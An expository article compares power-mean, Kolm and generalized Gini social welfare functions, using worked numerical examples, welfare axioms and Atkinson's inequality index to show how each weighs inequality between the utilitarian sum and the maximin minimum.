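# Power-mean, Kolm and Gini social welfare functions: how they weigh inequality between the utilitarian sum and the egalitarian minimum

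## Utility vectors, the sum, the minimum and the axioms between them

A social welfare function is a rule that takes a number for each person's well-being and returns a single number for the group. A higher number means a better distribution. Economists use such rules to compare taxes, health programmes or climate policies whose gains and losses fall on different people, and philosophers use them to state exactly how much weight a theory of justice gives to the worse off. Computer scientists use them too. In *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026) build them into an algorithm that learns over time how to divide scarce resources, such as tutoring slots or visits from community health workers, among a fixed group of people.

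Two rules mark the ends of the range. The utilitarian rule, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, ranks distributions by the sum of utilities or, when the number of people is fixed, by their mean. Maximin ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person alone. Take three people and two possible distributions, X = (1, 4, 10) and Y = (3, 4, 5). X has a mean of 5 and a minimum of 1, while Y has a mean of 4 and a minimum of 3, so the utilitarian rule ranks X higher and maximin ranks Y higher. Going from X to Y, the best-off person loses 5 units and the worst-off person gains 2.

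Most people would want to know more before saying that 2 units at the bottom are always worth 5 at the top, or that they never are. Three families of functions give intermediate answers. Rankings by power means don't change when every utility doubles, rankings by Kolm functions don't change when every utility rises by the same amount, and generalized Gini functions weight each utility by its position in the order from worst off to best off. Each family contains both the sum and the minimum, at least as limits. Computer scientists usually call the minimum "egalitarian welfare", and *Optimal Voting* (2026) also calls it "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls. The second name is loose because Rawls applied his principle to primary goods (basic liberties, income and other all-purpose means), not to utilities.

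### One comparable number per person

Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, divides the method into a measure of well-being, which turns an outcome into a vector with one number for each person, and a rule that ranks the vectors. The power means, the Kolm functions and the Gini functions are ranking rules that take the measure as given. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, interpret the numbers as lifetime well-being, including enjoyment, health, length of life, autonomy and good relationships. Utility in this sense can differ from a person's actual preferences, because people also choose out of altruism or on bad information.

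Welfarism, the assumption that the utility vector contains everything relevant, is a substantial one. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) sets out what it rests on. Suppose a method of social evaluation has to work for every conceivable set of utility functions over at least three alternatives. Then a single ranking of utility vectors settles every comparison if and only if two conditions hold. Two alternatives must be equally good if each person is as well off in one as in the other, and the ranking of two alternatives must depend only on people's utilities in those two. Most of welfarism's ethical content lies in the first condition. It implies that a law that protects liberty is no better than one that does not, unless someone's life goes better as a result.

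Amartya Sen, the economist who did most to develop this framework, has also criticized it. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, points out that people in lasting poverty may learn to take pleasure in small things and to want only what is within reach, so a number based on pleasure or desire would not reflect their deprivation. This is a serious objection to some measures of utility but a much weaker one to the ranking rules, because the entries in a utility vector can also record life expectancy or a person's set of opportunities, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) observe in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. Nebel adds that someone who values other things besides well-being still needs a way to rank distributions of well-being.

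The entries also have to be comparable between people, and for decades economists doubted that they could be. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," the economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1938. Accordingly, in 1951 Kenneth Arrow built modern social choice theory on only each person's ranking of the alternatives. He proved that no method of combining such rankings can respect unanimous preferences, decide each pair of alternatives using only the preferences over that pair, work for every set of preferences and avoid a dictator. In 1970 Sen replaced the rankings with utility functions and let the theorist specify which comparisons between people are meaningful. Arrow's impossibility remains if the theorist measures the strength of each person's preferences without comparing people, but it disappears once people can be compared, even if only by who is better off than whom. Roberts (2006),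 in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, later argued that this escape is narrow because the rules it allows must still be insensitive to a range of distributional issues. The functions themselves came from the study of income inequality. Serge-Christophe Kolm in 1969 and Anthony Atkinson in 1970 both derived measures of inequality from social welfare functions. Aaberge et al. (2017) recall that Atkinson learned of Kolm's work only after a journal had accepted his own.

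### Utility is not income

Much of the classic literature that followed Kolm and Atkinson is about income, but its formulas look the same as formulas about utility. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, states that Atkinson's function represents how an independent judge evaluates a list of incomes, not anyone's utility. The distinction matters because a utilitarian, who has no aversion to unequal utilities, may still have strong reasons to equalize incomes.

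Hugh Dalton's 1920 article on inequality contains a utilitarian argument for transferring income from richer to poorer people. According to the History of Economic Thought Website, Dalton adopted Arthur Pigou's idea of total welfare as the sum of individual welfares and assumed that everyone has the same concave utility curve, so that each further unit of income adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of income, for example, incomes of 1 and 9 give utilities of 1 and 3, for a total of 4. Incomes of 5 and 5 give each person a utility of about 2.24, for a total of about 4.47. The utilitarian therefore recommends the transfer, but only because the poorer person gains more utility than the richer one loses.

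The recommendation changes if people differ in how much utility they get from the same income. In Sen's example, one person gets less because of a handicap. Suppose this person's utility is half the square root of income, the other person's is the full square root, and there are 10 units of income to divide. The sum is highest when the handicapped person receives 2 and the other receives 8. Their utilities are then about 0.71 and 2.83, which are further apart than the 1.12 and 2.24 they would have under an equal split. The same rule that equalized incomes in Dalton's case now gives less income to the person who would be worse off even under an equal split.

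The two kinds of aversion are hard to tell apart in data on incomes. If utility is the square root of income, a judge who adds up the square roots of utilities is in effect adding up the fourth roots of incomes. A utilitarian who thinks that utility is the fourth root of income would rank all income distributions the same way as this judge. For a related reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* objects to calling an index of income inequality "ethical" when it is based on a utilitarian sum, because the index then reflects only how quickly marginal utility falls, which is an empirical matter. The numbers in X and Y are utilities, so they already account for any diminishing returns to income.

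### Maximin and leximin

D'Aspremont and Gevers trace maximin to Kolm in 1966 and Rawls in 1971. An awkward consequence of maximin's simplicity is that it can treat distributions as equally good even when one person gains and nobody loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6). One person gains at each step, but maximin treats all three as equally good because their minimum is 1.

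Leximin fixes this by comparing the worst-off people first, then, if they are equally well off, the second worst-off, then the third, and so on until two levels differ. Two distributions tie only if they contain exactly the same utility levels. Leximin ranks the three distributions above in increasing order, and it agrees with maximin whenever the minima differ, so it also ranks Y above X.

Maximin and leximin both give the worst-off person absolute priority, which is the standard criticism of them. Under either rule, (1.01, 1.01, 1.01) is better than X = (1, 4, 10), because a gain of 0.01 for the worst-off person outweighs losses of 2.99 and 8.99 for the others. The utilitarian rule may err in the opposite direction, since it ranks (0, 0, 15.1) above (5, 5, 5). Neither maximin nor leximin favours making some people worse off solely for the sake of equality. Leximin ranks (1, 1, 1) below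 X, while maximin ranks the two equally, which is still a flaw.

### Five axioms

Intuitions about particular cases are a limited guide, so much of the theory relies on axioms. These are general conditions on a ranking that one can assess before knowing which rules meet them. Nebel discusses five axioms in a review of the legal scholar Matthew Adler's work.

Strong Pareto holds that a distribution is better if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Anonymity holds that two distributions are equally good if they differ only in who has which utility level. The Pigou-Dalton principle holds that a lossless transfer of utility from a better-off to a worse-off person makes a distribution better if it leaves everyone else as they were and does not reverse the order of the two. In symbols, the better-off person goes from h to h − Δ and the worse-off person from l to l +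 Δ, where Δ is positive and h − Δ is at least l + Δ. Separability requires that the ranking of two distributions not depend on the utility level of anyone whose utility is the same in both. Continuity requires that if one distribution is better than another, it stays better after any sufficiently small change in utilities.

| Axiom | Numerical test | Sum | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
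| Strong Pareto | (3, 4, 6) must beat (3, 4, 5) | Holds | Fails: both have minimum 3 | Holds |
| Anonymity | (10, 4, 1) must tie with (1, 4, 10) | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Pigou-Dalton | (1, 5, 9) must beat (1, 4, 10) | Fails: both sum to 15 | Fails: both have minimum 1 | Holds |
| Separability | (2, 5, z) against (3, 3, z) must give the same result for every z | Holds | Fails: the second wins at z = 10, but they tie at z = 1 | Holds |
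| Continuity | If (3, 4, 6) beats (3, 4, 5), so must (3 − ε, 4, 6) for small enough ε | Holds | Holds | Fails for every ε above 0 |

A single failed test shows that a rule violates an axiom, but a passed test doesn't prove that the rule always satisfies it. Blackorby and Bossert confirm the passes for every axiom except Pigou-Dalton, for which Nebel confirms leximin's pass. Maximin comes closer to satisfying the Pigou-Dalton principle than the table suggests. It never counts a Pigou-Dalton transfer as a worsening, and it counts one as an improvement whenever the minimum rises. In the example, the transfer goes to someone in the middle, so the minimum stays the same.

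Anonymity is the least disputed of the five axioms, although it excludes power means and Kolm functions that give some named individuals more weight than others, which Pardeshi and colleagues allow. Continuity rules out giving the worse-off absolute priority while using the utilities of the better-off to break ties, as leximin does. Leximin ranks (3, 4, 6) above (3, 4, 5) because one person has an extra unit, but it reverses the ranking if the worst-off person in the first vector loses even a millionth of a unit.

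The Pigou-Dalton principle has attracted more opposition. Creedy mentions a judge who objects to a transfer from the richest person to the second richest because it leaves the two of them together further from everyone else. Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, argue that the modern version of the principle may be inappropriate, given how people seem to perceive income inequality. These objections concern whether such a transfer reduces inequality, or whether a transfer of income does good. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, defends a different claim, about utility. He starts from the idea that people have claims to a distribution in which they are better off. In a lossless transfer, two people have competing claims to equal amounts, and the worse-off person's claim is stronger, provided that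 this person is not responsible for being worse off. Adler concedes that other ways of thinking about justice, including choice behind a veil of ignorance, do not clearly support the principle. He also warns that it can conflict with Pareto when applied to goods other than well-being, which is another reason to keep utility and income separate.

Separability is even more contestable, as Adler himself says. The argument for it is that people unaffected by a choice need not influence it, even through their level of well-being. But some egalitarians hold that a benefit to a person at level 3 matters more if everyone else is at 10 than if everyone else is at 3, and no separable rule can express that view. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed giving priority to people because they are badly off in absolute terms, however well or badly off others are. This "priority view" is usually formalized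 as a separable function. Separability and the Pigou-Dalton principle are logically independent, since the sum is separable but violates Pigou-Dalton, while a Gini function with strictly decreasing rank weights satisfies Pigou-Dalton but is not separable. With only two people, strong Pareto already implies separability, so the disagreement arises only with three or more.

None of the three rules in the table satisfies all five axioms, but it is easy to find rules that do. Nebel's general recipe is to apply a function g, which always rises but ever more slowly, to each person's utility and add up the results. If g is the square root, X scores 1 + 2 + 3.16 = 6.16 and Y scores 1.73 + 2 + 2.24 = 5.97, so X is better. If g is the logarithm, X scores 3.69 and Y scores 4.09, so Y is better. Both versions satisfy all five axioms for positive utilities, so the axioms do not determine whether X or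 Y is better. Strong Pareto does not apply because one person gains and another loses. The Pigou-Dalton principle does not apply either, because only 2 of the 5 units taken from the best-off person reach the worst-off and the other 3 are lost. How large a loss is acceptable is a further value judgement, which the parameters of the three families express.

### The equally distributed equivalent

The scores just given are fine for ranking X and Y, but 6.16 is not an amount of utility, and one cannot set it beside the 3.69 from the logarithms. Kolm's solution, which Atkinson made popular, was to ask a different question about each distribution: what level of utility, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as this? That level is the equally distributed equivalent. For a social welfare function W and utilities u₁ to uₙ, it is the number e for which

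W(e, e, …, e) = W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).

Under the square-root rule, three people at level e score 3√e. Setting this equal to X's score of 6.16 gives e = 4.22. The same calculation for Y gives 3.96. The logarithmic rule gives 3.42 for X and 3.91 for Y. All four numbers are levels of utility per person, and under each rule they rank X and Y as the original scores did.

The gap between the mean and the equally distributed equivalent measures the loss from inequality. X has a mean of 5. Under the square-root rule, its loss is 0.78 units per person, or about 16 per cent of the mean. Under the logarithmic rule, it is 1.58 units, or 32 per cent. This percentage, one minus the ratio of the equally distributed equivalent to the mean, has the same form as Atkinson's index of inequality, which he applied to incomes rather than utilities.

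The formulas that Pardeshi and colleagues use for power means and Kolm functions produce this number directly, so if everyone has 4, the result is 4. The same is true of a Gini function if its weights add up to one. Members of different families can therefore be compared by the utility level they assign to the same distribution. Leximin assigns no such level to X. It ranks (1, 1, 1) below X but ranks every equal distribution with a level even slightly above 1 above X, so no equal distribution is exactly as good as X. More generally, no assignment of numbers to vectors can reproduce the leximin ranking, and strictly speaking leximin is a ranking, not a social welfare function.

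For every rule in the three families that weights individuals equally, the equally distributed equivalent lies between the minimum and the mean. For X it cannot be below 1, because nobody in X has less than 1. It also cannot exceed 5, because two lossless transfers turn X into (5, 5, 5), and no rule in the families counts either transfer as a loss. The first moves 4 units from the best-off to the worst-off person, and the second moves 1 unit from the best-off to the middle person. For Y the bounds are 3 and 4. Changing the degree of inequality aversion can therefore move the equivalent by at most 1 unit for Y and by up to 4 units for X.

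## Power means: aversion to inequality measured in ratios

To compute a power mean, raise each person's utility to a power q, take the weighted average of the results, and then undo the power by taking the q-th root:

M = (w₁u₁^q + w₂u₂^q + … + wₙuₙ^q)^(1/q), or (Σ wᵢuᵢ^q)^(1/q) for short.

The utilities u are positive, the individual weights w are positive and add up to 1, and the exponent q is at most 1. With equal weights, each w is 1/n. At q = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean. At q = 1/2 it gives the equally distributed equivalent of the square-root rule, which is 4.22 for X = (1, 4, 10). At q = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is 1/0.45 = 2.22 for X, since the reciprocals of 1, 4 and 10 average 0.45.

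Dropping the outer root does not change the ranking if the sign is flipped for negative exponents. The flip is needed because a negative power turns high utilities into low numbers. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), which develops algorithms for dividing items, drops the root and maximizes Σ wᵢuᵢ^q when q is positive and minus that sum when q is negative. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, points out that without the root, the scale and even the unit of the result vary wildly from one exponent to the next, so a given margin of error means little. With the root, the result is always an amount of utility.

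With an exponent above 1, more inequality raises the score for a fixed mean. At q = 2, X scores 6.24, above its mean of 5. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) uses such exponents only for harms, where the largest entries belong to the worst-off groups and a lower score is better.

### The geometric mean at q = 0

The formula breaks down at q = 0, since there is no zeroth root, but it has a limit there. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, a book that uses power means to measure biological diversity, finds the limit by taking logarithms:

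log M = log(Σ wᵢuᵢ^q) / q.

The logarithm of the power mean is log(Σ wᵢuᵢ^q) / q. As q approaches 0, every uᵢ^q approaches 1, and since the weights add up to 1, the numerator approaches log 1 = 0. The denominator also approaches 0, so by l'Hôpital's rule we can replace each with its derivative with respect to q. The derivative of the denominator is 1, and that of the numerator is (Σ wᵢuᵢ^q log uᵢ) / (Σ wᵢuᵢ^q), which approaches Σ wᵢ log uᵢ. Exponentiating this limit gives the weighted geometric mean, Π uᵢ^(wᵢ).

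With equal weights, this is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the utilities, and it ranks distributions in the same order as the logarithmic rule. The product is 40 for X and 60 for Y = (3, 4, 5), so Y is better, with a geometric mean of 3.91 compared with 3.42 for X. The power mean of X is 3.58 at q = 0.1 and 3.44 at q = 0.01, and it approaches 3.42 as q approaches 0.

Computer scientists call this case Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. Under it, doubling one person's utility exactly makes up for halving another's, however well off the two are. X therefore ties with (2, 4, 5), in which the worst-off person has gained 1 unit and the best-off person has lost 5. Y gives the worst-off person one more unit than (2, 4, 5) does.

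If anyone has a utility of zero, the power mean is zero for every q at or below 0, so (0, 5, 5) ties with (0, 100, 100). Cousins describes this as a form of "minority rule", because no gain to anyone else can raise welfare until the person at zero gains. Requiring every gain to count, even when someone has zero, excludes Nash welfare (q = 0) and leaves only exponents above 0. A defence of this feature is that it prevents a rule from accepting one person's ruin in exchange for gains to others. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that utilitarianism would accept such sacrifices to benefit a "utility monster", a being that gets enormous utility from whatever it consumes. Below q = 0 the protection is stronger, because there is a limit to how much one person's gains can raise the power mean. At q = −1, X scores 2.22, and it could not score more than 2.40 even if the best-off person's utility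 grew without limit.

### Atkinson's construction and his index

Economists usually describe power means by their inequality aversion, η = 1 − q, which is zero for the utilitarian mean and grows as q falls.

| q | η | Name | X = (1, 4, 10) | Y = (3, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Arithmetic mean | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | | 4.22 | 3.96 |
| 0 | 1 | Geometric mean, Nash welfare | 3.42 | 3.91 |
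| −1 | 2 | Harmonic mean | 2.22 | 3.83 |
| −2 | 3 | | 1.67 | 3.75 |

The parameter comes from Atkinson's article *On the measurement of inequality* (1970), the counterpart to Kolm's work of 1969. Dalton had measured inequality by dividing the average utility of the actual incomes by the utility of the mean income and subtracting the result from 1. According to *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017), this confused the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, who replied in 1921 that he and his compatriots were measuring the inequality of incomes, not of welfare. Atkinson was also interested in the inequality of incomes, but he argued that any measure of it presupposes some concept of social welfare. His u(y) is the value a social planner places on an income y.

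Atkinson also repaired a defect in Dalton's formula. Take incomes of 1, 4 and 10 and let u be the square root. Dalton's measure is then 0.081. Adding 10 to u for everyone changes no comparison between distributions, yet it lowers the measure to 0.015. Atkinson compared incomes instead of values of u. His index is

A = 1 − e/μ,

where μ is the mean and e is the equally distributed equivalent. In this example it is 0.156 with or without the extra 10.

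To choose u, Atkinson required that the index stay the same when all incomes change in the same proportion. The planner must then trade income between people with incomes of 1 and 2 at the same rate as between people with 2 and 4, or 50 and 100. This rate is the slope of u at the poorer person's income divided by its slope at the richer person's. For the rate to depend only on the ratio of the two incomes, the slope must be proportional to y^(−η). The function with that slope is y^(1−η)/(1−η), or log y when η is 1. With this u, the equally distributed equivalent is the power mean with q = 1 − η.

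Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright (2018) write in *Anthony Barnes Atkinson* that one of the main contributions of Atkinson's article was to make clear that no index of inequality is purely statistical. Each gives more weight to some part of the distribution, and Atkinson's parameter makes that choice explicit.

An index value such as 0.25 is hard to interpret, and it conveys very little unless η is reported with it. Creedy suggests asking how two people would have to share a cake to produce that value. At η = 0.9, the larger share would be 84 per cent, and at η = 0.5 it would be 93 per cent. At η = 0.2, no division of the cake is unequal enough, because the index is only 0.16 even if one person takes everything.

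The choice of η can also determine which of two distributions counts as more unequal. *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* notes that a change can improve one part of the income distribution by reducing poverty and worsen another by moving income from the middle class to the rich. Going from (1, 4, 10) to (2, 2, 11) does both while keeping the total at 15. At η = 0.5 the index rises from 0.156 to 0.161, but at η = 1 it falls from 0.316 to 0.294. According to Creedy, such mixed changes are more common in practice than clear-cut ones. Atkinson found that his ranking of countries shifted substantially as he raised η.

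Rearranging the definition of the index gives e = μ(1 − A), so welfare is the mean multiplied by a measure of equality. If the index rises from 0.25 to 0.30, equality falls from 0.75 to 0.70, and the mean has to rise by about 7 per cent to keep welfare the same. The same trade-off holds for any index of the form 1 − e/μ, including Gini's. Power means differ from the other welfare functions in how they trade off the utilities of particular people.

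### The exchange rate between two people

Suppose one person's utility rises by a tiny amount. *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (2026), a machine-learning paper, works out how fast the power mean rises in response:

∂M/∂uᵢ = wᵢ · uᵢ^(q−1) · M^(1−q).

The last factor is the same for everyone, so it cancels when one divides the poorer person's rate by the richer person's. With equal weights, what remains is

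value of a unit to the poorer person = (richer/poorer)^η units to the richer person.

"Richer" and "poorer" stand for the two utility levels. In the utilitarian case, η = 0, the rate is always 1. At η = 1 the rate equals the ratio itself, so in X a little extra utility for the person at 1 is worth ten times as much as for the person at 10. At η = 3, if one person is twice as well off as the other, a little extra utility for the worse-off person is worth 2³ = 8 times as much.

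Atkinson explained the rate with a leaky bucket that carries income from a richer person to a poorer one. If the richer person has twice the income of the poorer, a judge with η = 0.2 tolerates a leak of up to 13 per cent. A judge with η = 1 tolerates a leak of up to half, and one with η = 3 tolerates a leak of up to seven-eighths.

The 8-to-1 rate holds only for infinitesimal gifts, as Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025) stress in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*. Take the same two people, at 1 and 2, with η still at 3. If the poorer person gains 0.01, the richer person can lose at most 0.074 without lowering social welfare, or 7.4 per unit given. For a gift of 0.1, the most is 0.46, or 4.6 per unit. For a gift of 1, it is 1, because the two people have changed places. The rate falls as the gap closes, so even with a large η, losses at the initial rate are not justified all the way to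 equality.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano also ask how much one person may have to sacrifice when another's gain has no limit. They write about income but note that the analysis applies to any comparable measure of advantage. When two people start at the same level y and one gains indefinitely, the rule allows the other to lose everything if η is 1 or less. With Nash welfare, for instance, (0.01, 2500) is as good as (5, 5). If η is above 1, the value of the gain is bounded, and the other person always keeps at least the fraction 2^(1/(1−η)) of y, which is half at η = 2 and about 71 per cent at η = 3. They find the complete sacrifice hard to defend and conclude that η should exceed 1, although applied work often uses 0.5 or 1.

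The guarantee weakens when several people gain at once. With two gainers, the protected fraction is 3^(1/(1−η)), or a third at η = 2. With 99 gainers, it is 100^(1/(1−η)), or 1 per cent at η = 2 and 10 per cent at η = 3. So every power mean with a finite η lets enough large gains to better-off people outweigh a severe loss to one person. A higher finite η will not satisfy someone who objects to any such aggregation.

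### Rescaling and shifting

The exchange rate depends only on the ratio of two utilities, so multiplying all utilities by the same number does not change it. At q = 0, multiplying by ten raises the equivalent of X from 3.42 to 34.2 and that of Y from 3.91 to 39.1, and Y is still better. Adding the same amount to everyone changes the ratios and can reverse the ranking. With 10 extra units each, X becomes (11, 14, 20) and Y becomes (13, 14, 15). Their geometric means are 14.55 and 13.98, so X is now better.

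The exchange rate explains the reversal. Going from X to Y takes 5 units from the best-off person and gives 2 to the worst-off, so the best-off person loses 2.5 units for each unit the worst-off gains. In the original X, the rate between these two people starts at 10, and although it falls as they move closer together, the move is worthwhile on balance. After the addition, the rate starts at 20/11, or about 1.8, and falls from there, so it stays below 2.5 throughout.

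This judgement is open to dispute. The gap between top and bottom in X is 9 units both before and after, so someone who measures inequality by gaps will see no reason to change the verdict. A defender of the power mean can reply that having a tenth of someone else's utility is worse than having more than half of it. This reply assumes that the zero of the utility scale is meaningful, and it does not apply to negative utilities, for which the formula generally fails.

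Pardeshi and colleagues say that power means satisfy "relative inequality aversion", which they define as M(au) = a·M(u) for every positive number a, so multiplying all utilities by a multiplies the result by a. This name can mislead, because the arithmetic mean also satisfies the equation and has no aversion to inequality. The maximum, which is the utility of the best-off person, satisfies it too, and *Optimal Voting* includes the maximum among its power means as a measure of unfairness. Leinster uses a more neutral name for the equation, homogeneity. A power mean is averse to inequality when its exponent is below 1, and the equation only ensures that this aversion depends on the ratios between utilities.

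### What individual weights mean and what they cost

The weights w let some entries count for more than others. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, interpret a weight as a person's impact on the decision, so equal weights mean an equal say. They want to infer a decision maker's exponent and weights from past choices, such as a food charity's allocations, which affect donors, volunteers and recipient organizations. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people if the weights are known, but slightly faster than the number of people if they are unknown.

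Cousins concedes in the 2021 paper that weights may seem "antithetical to fairness" but offers the harmless interpretation that they are population sizes. Suppose a fifth of a population has utility 1 and the rest have utility 2. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, splitting the larger group into two groups weighted 0.4 each leaves the power mean unchanged. If each group counted equally, the same split would raise the geometric mean from 1.41 to 1.59, although nobody's utility had changed.

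Group weights work only if each group's entry reflects the inequality inside the group. Suppose the two worst-off people in X form a group with weight 2/3. Their geometric mean is 2, and combining it with the third person's 10 gives 3.42, as before. Using their arithmetic mean of 2.5 instead gives 3.97, because the arithmetic mean ignores the inequality between 1 and 4. Leinster proves more generally that the weighted power mean of the groups' power means equals the power mean of the whole population when the exponent is the same within groups as between them.

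Weights can also express a judgement that some people have stronger claims, for example because they are not responsible for being badly off. It is best to keep such judgements separate from head counts. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) does this by deriving normative weights from demographic weights, which are the population shares of different types of people. The two sets of weights are equal when the planner has no aversion to inequality of opportunity.

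Unequal weights on individuals violate anonymity. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and q = 0.5, for example, the distribution (1, 2) scores 1.77, while (2, 1) scores 1.17. Cousins's 2023 axioms therefore replace anonymity with a weaker condition, under which swapping two people makes no difference if their weights move with them.

The Pigou-Dalton principle can fail too. In the same example, move 0.1 units from the person at 2 to the person at 1. The distribution becomes (1.1, 1.9) and the score drops from 1.77 to 1.72. The transfer reduces inequality without loss, but the richer person's weight is four times the poorer person's, and the ratio of 2 justifies an exchange rate of only √2, about 1.41. At the margin, the rule approves of a transfer only if

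(richer/poorer)^η > richer person's weight / poorer person's weight.

Here η would have to exceed 2. Even then the rule would stop short of equality, since the left side shrinks towards 1 as the two people's utilities converge. With a fixed total, the best ratio between their utilities is 4^(1/η), which is 1.59 at η = 3. At η = 0.5 it is 16, so in this example the rule would take utility from the person who has less. If individuals have unequal weights, the rule rejects some Pigou-Dalton transfers at any finite η.

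This objection disappears if the weights are group sizes. Suppose 20 people are at 1 and 80 are at 2. Taking 0.1 from each of the 80 yields 8 units, but giving 0.1 to each of the 20 uses only 2, so the step from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9) destroys 6 units. A lossless transfer would give each of the 20 people 0.4, resulting in (1.4, 1.9), which scores 1.79, compared with 1.77 for (1, 2). Cousins therefore restates the transfer principle so that the weighted mean stays fixed, and every power mean with q at most 1 satisfies this version.

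Weights for need are harder to justify. In *Inequality and Welfare Evaluation of Heterogeneous Income Distributions*, Shorrocks (2004) considers people who need different incomes to reach the same standard of living. He proves that two attractive principles are compatible only in exceptional circumstances: that transferring income to someone worse off always raises welfare, and that welfare stays the same if one person takes the place of another with the same standard of living but different characteristics. Glewwe (1991), in *Household equivalence scales and the measurement of inequality*, had already shown a similar conflict in measuring inequality between households, where a transfer from poor to rich could lower measured inequality. For judgements of welfare, Shorrocks keeps the second principle and weights each household by the number of people in it. A larger weight for a person with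 greater needs would violate that principle, so needs have to enter through the utility numbers, as a lower standard of living from the same income.

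## The Kolm family: aversion to inequality measured in differences

A judge who measures inequality by gaps needs a function that still ranks X = (1, 4, 10) and Y = (3, 4, 5) the same way after everyone gains 10 units. Kolm's function does:

M = −(1/α) log(Σ wᵢe^(−αuᵢ)).

The individual weights w again add up to 1, log is the natural logarithm, e is the constant 2.718…, and the positive number α measures the aversion to inequality. The equally distributed equivalent is M itself.

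M is the logarithm of the average of e^(−αu), divided by −α, where u is each person's utility. With equal weights and α = 0.1, the three people in X contribute 0.905, 0.670 and 0.368 to the average. The average is 0.648, its logarithm is −0.434, and M is 4.34. For Y, M is 3.97, so X is better. The exponential flattens as u grows, so an extra unit changes the average less if it goes to someone already well off.

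The formula is undefined at α = 0, but l'Hôpital's rule again gives a limit. As α approaches 0, so does −log(Σ wᵢe^(−αuᵢ)). The derivative of this expression with respect to α is (Σ wᵢuᵢe^(−αuᵢ)) / (Σ wᵢe^(−αuᵢ)), and the derivative of α is 1. Every exponential approaches 1, so M approaches Σ wᵢuᵢ, the weighted mean. As α grows without limit, M approaches the minimum.

| α | X = (1, 4, 10) | Y = (3, 4, 5) |
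|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.34 | 3.97 |
| 0.2 | 3.80 | 3.93 |
| 0.5 | 2.78 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 3.69 |

Pardeshi and colleagues write the Kolm function with a negative parameter, q = −α, which makes it look more like the power mean. The resemblance can mislead readers, because a parameter of 0 gives Nash welfare in the power-mean family but the utilitarian mean in the Kolm family.

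Many papers call M the Kolm-Pollak function, adding the name of the economist Robert Pollak, who worked with the exponential form in consumer theory. His *Additive Utility Functions and Linear Engel Curves* (1971) is about a single consumer whose utility is a sum with one term for each good. Economists already knew that if such a consumer's purchases all rise in proportion to spending, the terms must be power functions or logarithms. Pollak considered this proportionality too unrealistic for studying demand, so he looked for terms that make purchases rise along a straight line as income grows, without requiring the line to start at zero. Exponentials are among these terms. If we replace goods with people, the exponential sum becomes the one inside Kolm's logarithm.

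### Equal additions and negative utilities

Suppose everyone gains a units. Each term e^(−αuᵢ) turns into e^(−αuᵢ) · e^(−αa). The second factor is the same for everyone, so it comes out of the sum, and its logarithm is −αa. Dividing by −α leaves +a:

M(u₁ + a, …, uₙ + a) = M(u₁, …, uₙ) + a.

With 10 extra units each, X scores 14.34 and Y scores 13.97. Every score rises by the same amount, so the ranking cannot change.

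Pardeshi and colleagues call this equation "absolute inequality aversion". Like "relative inequality aversion", the name is misleading, because the arithmetic mean, which ignores inequality, also satisfies the equation. The equation expresses translation invariance, and the aversion comes from α being positive. When α is negative, the equation still holds, but inequality raises the score. At α = −0.1, for example, X scores 5.72, above its mean of 5.

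A negative α is useful for quantities where less is better. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) applies the function to the distances that residents travel to a service. The score is the mean distance plus a penalty for unequal access. As α falls from 0 towards minus infinity, the score moves from the mean distance to the longest distance.

Kolm's function can handle negative utilities, since e^(−αu) is positive for every u. If everyone in X loses 5 units, the vector becomes (−4, −1, 5), and M at α = 0.1 falls from 4.34 to −0.66. Similarly, *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement* (Bossert, D'Ambrosio and Kamaga, 2020) lets incomes take any real value for translation-invariant inequality measures but only positive values for scale-invariant ones. Because zero has no special role in Kolm's function, other people's gains still raise welfare when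 one person's utility is zero, whereas under Nash welfare they make no difference.

Translation invariance also limits the effect of measurement error. If no utility is off by more than 0.5, M is off by at most 0.5, whatever α is, because the true score must lie between the scores one gets by lowering and by raising every entry by 0.5. For power means, Pardeshi and colleagues give a looser general bound, which multiplies the error by the ratio of the highest possible utility to the lowest. With utilities between 1 and 10, that bound allows the score to be off by 5.

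### What a gap is worth

A tiny gain for one person raises M at the rate

∂M/∂uᵢ = wᵢe^(−αuᵢ) / Σ wⱼe^(−αuⱼ).

The denominator is the same for everyone. With equal weights, dividing the poorer person's rate by the richer person's leaves

value of a unit to the poorer person = e^(α × (richer − poorer)) units to the richer person.

At α = 0.1, the rate between the worst-off and best-off people in X is e^0.9, or about 2.46. In the step from X to Y, the best-off person loses 2.5 units for each unit the worst-off person gains. This is more than the rate allows even at the start, and the rate falls as the gap closes, so the step lowers social welfare. Adding 10 to everyone leaves the gap at 9 and the rate at 2.46.

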